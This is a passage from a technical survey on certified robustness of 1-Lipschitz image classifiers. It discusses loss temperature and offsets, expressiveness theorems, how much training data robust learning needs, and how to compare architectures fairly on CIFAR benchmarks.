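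Four of the six people behind the slides also co-wrote the paper by Béthune and colleagues, which takes a milder position. Béthune and colleagues argue that cross-entropy can work well once the temperature is tuned, although margin-based losses have advantages. Evidence from later work fits this position better. At t = 1 and u = 0, cross-entropy does cause the problems the slides allude to, but an offset and a lower temperature bring it close to a hinge loss.

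### The reply by Béthune and colleagues

The main argument in the reply is that any unconstrained network g has some finite Lipschitz constant L, so g/L is a 1-Lipschitz function that predicts the same class as g for every input. The two therefore have the same accuracy, and the same perturbations change their predictions. Béthune and colleagues conclude that the Lipschitz constraint limits how steep the scores are but not the shape of the decision boundary.

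They illustrate this with a boundary based on the Koch snowflake, a curve made by repeatedly adding smaller triangles to its edges. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the signed distance to the fourth stage of this curve over 160,000 pixels, and it learned a very jagged boundary. However, the network had the correct distance as a training target at every pixel, which an image classifier never has.

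Béthune and colleagues ran a harder test on CIFAR-100 with random labels. Since the labels have no connection to the images, a network can fit them only by memorizing each one. The network had two orthogonal layers of 1,024 units and a normalized output layer, with about 4.3 million weights in total for 50,000 images. They trained it for 250 epochs with cross-entropy at τ = 256, which is t = 1/256, and again with the hinge and Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss from the earlier work by Serrurier and colleagues. The table gives results on the training images in per cent.

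| Loss | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, t = 1/256 | 99.9 | 38.2 | 2.1 |
| Hinge with Kantorovich–Rubinstein term | 99.8 | 91 | 19 |

Both networks memorized almost every label, so the Lipschitz constraint did not prevent a small network from learning a very complicated decision boundary. Accuracy on new images was 1%, as expected with random labels and 100 classes.

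The two networks have the same architecture and almost the same accuracy, but their certificates differ greatly. At t = 1/256, an example with 99 rival classes with equal logits has a gradient weight of only 0.0003 once its margin reaches 0.05, so training does almost nothing to increase the margin further. This is a quarter of the margin that a 1-Lipschitz network needs for a certificate at 36/255. The hinge loss keeps its full gradient on each example up to a chosen margin, here 36/255, and its other term adds a small constant gradient that continues to increase the margin beyond that.

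The second row shows that a 1-Lipschitz network can memorize these labels robustly, although someone who saw only the first row might conclude that it cannot. Because the hinge loss is the low-temperature limit of cross-entropy with an offset, an offset would probably have raised the first row's certificates too. The experiment did not test cross-entropy with an offset, so it counts only against cross-entropy without one.

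The third piece of evidence comes from training on real labels. After Béthune and colleagues tuned the loss, a convolutional network with 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 without residual connections, batch normalization or dropout. They call the default temperature "partially responsible" for the poor accuracies in earlier papers and say that the set of functions these networks can represent is not the cause.

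"Partially" is a sensible qualifier because the effect of the default temperature, t = 1, depends on the input scale. On the [0,256] scale listed for these runs, the default would already favour clean accuracy. The default can explain an earlier paper's poor accuracy only if that paper's inputs were small enough to make t = 1 a high temperature.

### Representing a decision and certifying it

The rescaling argument proves that a suitable 1-Lipschitz function exists. It does not show whether practical networks, which constrain every layer separately, can represent that function.

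A plain ReLU or MaxMin network can be rescaled so that every layer meets the Lipschitz constraint without changing any of the network's decisions. If layer i has norm cᵢ, this means dividing its weights by cᵢ and its bias by c₁·c₂·…·cᵢ. Scaling the input of either activation by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so the final logits are the old ones divided by the product of all the norms, and their order stays the same.

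But the product of the norms is usually much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, and normalizing the layers after training divides the margins by that product. For one CIFAR-10 network described earlier, the product is 325, so a margin of 10 becomes 0.031 and certifies a radius of 0.022. Prach and Lampert (2022) warned that this normalization works poorly in practice because it compresses the range of the outputs. They compared the effect to a loss of capacity that keeps a network from fitting the data. If the biases are rescaled correctly, the network still fits the data as well as before, and only its certificates become useless.

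The procedure does not cover networks that require exactly orthogonal layers. All singular values of an orthogonal matrix are 1, but dividing a matrix by its largest singular value usually leaves the others below 1. Béthune and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation theorem they rely on uses different norm constraints, and that nobody had proved one for the orthogonal networks in their experiments. They add that they had not come across a function that these networks failed to approximate.

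For ℓ∞ perturbations, some Lipschitz networks can certify only a small fraction of the possible radius. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied networks made of norm-constrained linear layers and activations that act on one value at a time. They considered datasets of points with d coordinates, each 0 or 1, whose label does not depend on the order of the coordinates. An example is logical AND, which is 1 only if every coordinate is 1. Any two different points are 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so some 1-Lipschitz function certifies a radius of 1/2 at every point. For any non-constant labelling of this kind, they construct a dataset on which no network of the type they studied can certify a radius greater than 1/(2d) at every point.

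The AND function shows where the 1/(2d) limit comes from. A linear layer can average the inputs, which gives 1 if all of them are 1 and 1 − 1/d if exactly one is 0. A threshold halfway between these values classifies every input correctly but leaves a radius of 1/(2d). The minimum of the inputs would fall from 1 to 0 when one input is 0, giving a radius of 1/2, but these networks cannot compute a minimum without violating their norm constraint. With 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the limit is 0.00016.

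This limit holds for every network of the type, however it was trained, so changing the temperature cannot remove it, but changing the architecture can. GroupSort networks sort their values and can therefore compute minimums and maximums. MaxMin, which only sorts pairs, needs a depth that grows in proportion to d for some of these functions. The ℓ∞-distance network can represent any Boolean function of this kind with two layers. The theorem concerns ℓ∞ perturbations and does not carry over to the Euclidean certificates discussed here, but it shows that a real limit of expressiveness can exist even though rescaling preserves every decision.

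The outlook for Euclidean distance is better. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study residual layers of the form

x − τ·Wᵀ·ReLU(Wx + b),

where the largest singular value of W is at most 1 and the step size τ (unrelated to temperature) is between 0 and 2. Each such layer is 1-Lipschitz. With a single input, W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the formula gives x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. One residual layer thus represents the function that an ordinary constrained ReLU layer could not, with the same activation.

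Murari and colleagues prove that networks of these layers can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily well on any closed and bounded set. Their first theorem lets both width and depth grow and leaves the norm of the first linear map unconstrained. It requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce in practice. Their second theorem keeps the width fixed and places norm-constrained linear maps between the residual layers, so every layer obeys a simple constraint.

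This theorem goes further than the rescaling argument because it also covers certificates. The signed distance to a decision boundary is a 1-Lipschitz function. If a network approximates it to within 0.01, the network's certified radius at a point 0.5 from the boundary is at least 0.49. For two classes, a network in this family can therefore combine any well-behaved boundary with nearly the best possible certificates. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network.

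### What remains after tuning

A lower temperature recovers much, but not all, of the clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Chiron and colleagues, an unconstrained ResNet-18 reached 92.95%, which was 4.4 points above their network with L = 128 and almost 15 points above the one with L = 4. The L = 128 network had almost no certificates, while the L = 4 network had the highest certified accuracy of the fixed-L networks.

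These gaps don't precisely measure how much the constraint lowers accuracy, because the unconstrained network also had a somewhat different architecture and accuracy was still rising at L = 128. Prach and Lampert came closer to isolating the effect of the loss. Their single 1-Lipschitz architecture had competitive clean accuracy with one loss and competitive certified accuracy with another, but no loss they tried produced both.

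In 2023, Prach and Lampert wrote that fitting the training data seems a bigger challenge for 1-Lipschitz networks than generalizing, and hoped that a more expressive activation would help. A year later, their experiment with a large offset showed that such networks can fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly but do not generalize nearly as well. That fit took 3,000 epochs, so the result of shorter training could easily have been mistaken for a lack of capacity. They now attribute the remaining difficulty to the amount of training data.

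*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* gives a theoretical example in which robust learning needs far more data than ordinary learning. Each input has d − 1 coordinates that are randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of them. The last coordinate equals the label times a tiny number δ, so an ordinary classifier can always read the label from its sign. A perturbation of size δ can set this coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier cannot use it and has to learn the rule itself.

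For n training examples, Prach and Lampert set the number of coordinates, d, to ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7. With 50,000 examples, d is 23 and there are about 4.2 million combinations, of which the training set can contain at most 1.2%. On the rest, no learning method can do better than guessing when averaged over the possible rules. Robust accuracy therefore stays below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

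Real images are less extreme, but Prach and Lampert found a similar structure in CIFAR-10. They split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them.

- Without the first 512 components, only about 2% of the variance is left, yet an ordinary network trained on what remains reaches about 85% test accuracy.
- The last 1,024 components contain 0.02% of the variance and still allow about 39%.
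- The first 16 contain 72% of the variance but give an ordinary network only about 43% on the test set, although it fits at least 99% of the training images.

They then combined the first 16 components with everything after the 512th. An ordinary network reached 86% test accuracy, while a 1-Lipschitz network reached 35% certified accuracy. The directions that generalize well here are too small for a robust classifier to use, and the large ones are easy to memorize but generalize poorly. Neither the temperature nor the offset changes this property of the images.

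The gain of about 5 points in certified accuracy per doubling of the data supports the same explanation. Prach and Lampert trained on smaller subsets for proportionally more epochs, which avoids the unequal training lengths in the subset experiment by Béthune and colleagues. More computation on the same images helped much less, and the benefit levelled off. Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the results followed an S-shaped curve that was nearly flat at chance level, rose steadily with each doubling, and flattened as accuracy approached 100%.

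The loss may also have affected the size of this trend. Prach and Lampert normally kept u = t = 1/4, whereas Béthune and colleagues found that higher temperatures work better with smaller training sets. Tuning the loss separately for each size would probably have improved results most for the smallest sets, which would have reduced the gain per doubling to somewhat less than 5 points. The trend would probably have remained, because the best certified accuracy over all temperatures also rose with the amount of data in the sweep by Béthune and colleagues.

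### Ranking architectures trained with different losses

Papers that introduce a new Lipschitz layer usually compare it with earlier ones in a table with one row per network. AOL-Large has 71.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.0% certified accuracy at 108/255. SOC-15, a 15-layer network of skew orthogonal convolutions that Singla and colleagues trained with certificate regularization, has 76.4% clean and 35.5% certified accuracy. In such a table, AOL looks much more robust and SOC more accurate.

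The loss alone could produce a difference of this size. When Prach and Lampert lowered the offset and temperature of the smaller AOL model by a factor of four, its clean accuracy rose from 70.4% to 77.4% and its certified accuracy fell from 47.9% to 33.0%. The first result is close to AOL-Large and the second is close to SOC-15. A straight line between them gives about 35.1% certified accuracy at SOC-15's clean accuracy, compared with 35.5% for SOC-15 itself. This rough estimate from two points suggests that the two architectures may lie on almost the same trade-off curve at this radius.

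Changing the loss can reverse the ranking of two networks. With its original loss, CPL-XL certifies fewer images at radius 108/255 than SOC-15, but with the calibrated loss of Losch and colleagues it certifies more.

*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) introduced the CPL layers and compared them with SOC networks that were not all trained with the same loss. For the main comparison, the authors retrained two plain SOC networks in their own setting, with normalized inputs and plain cross-entropy. They copied the results for the improved SOC networks of Singla and colleagues from the original paper, because the code was not yet public. Those networks were also trained with certificate regularization, which rewards a larger margin, so we cannot separate the effect of the SOC layers from that of the regularization in their rows of the table.

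Recent papers sometimes mention the problem but don't solve it. Hu and colleagues point out that AOL's lead over LipNeXt at radius 108/255 comes with lower accuracy elsewhere, but this does not show how LipNeXt would perform at that radius with a larger offset or a higher temperature.

Their table also includes SLL X-Large, a closer match for AOL-Large that was trained with the same form of loss. Its clean accuracy is 73.3%, about 2 points above AOL-Large, and its accuracy at radius 108/255 is 47.1%, about 2 points below. Losch and colleagues list 51.3% at that radius for their SLL-XL baseline, which would put SLL ahead on both measures, so the published figures do not settle even this comparison.

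Béthune and colleagues recommend comparing whole trade-off curves, because a single training run with fixed settings cannot show which of two architectures is better. This means training each architecture at several temperatures and offsets, and plotting certified accuracy at one radius against clean accuracy. An architecture is better at that radius if its curve is higher at every clean accuracy. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how much clean accuracy the user is willing to give up. All the networks should use the same training data, augmentation and input scale, since each of these can also move the curve.

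Training every network with the same loss is an alternative that needs less compute. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) used the same offset cross-entropy for every type of layer, with t = 1/4 and the offset of 0.40 that Prach and Lampert also used in 2023. Layers that differed greatly in memory use and computing time had similar certified accuracies. This agrees with the rough estimate for AOL and SOC, and with the later finding that fully connected and convolutional 1-Lipschitz networks perform about equally well when trained for long enough.

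Using the same loss settings for every network still does not guarantee a fair comparison. In networks that limit only each layer's largest singular value, signals tend to shrink from layer to layer, as Prach and Lampert noted in 2022, so the logits have a smaller range than in a network with orthogonal layers. The same t is then larger relative to the margins and acts like a higher temperature. A shared loss also gives only one point on each network's curve. Here the offset was chosen for a radius of 36/255, and the ranking could be different at 108/255.
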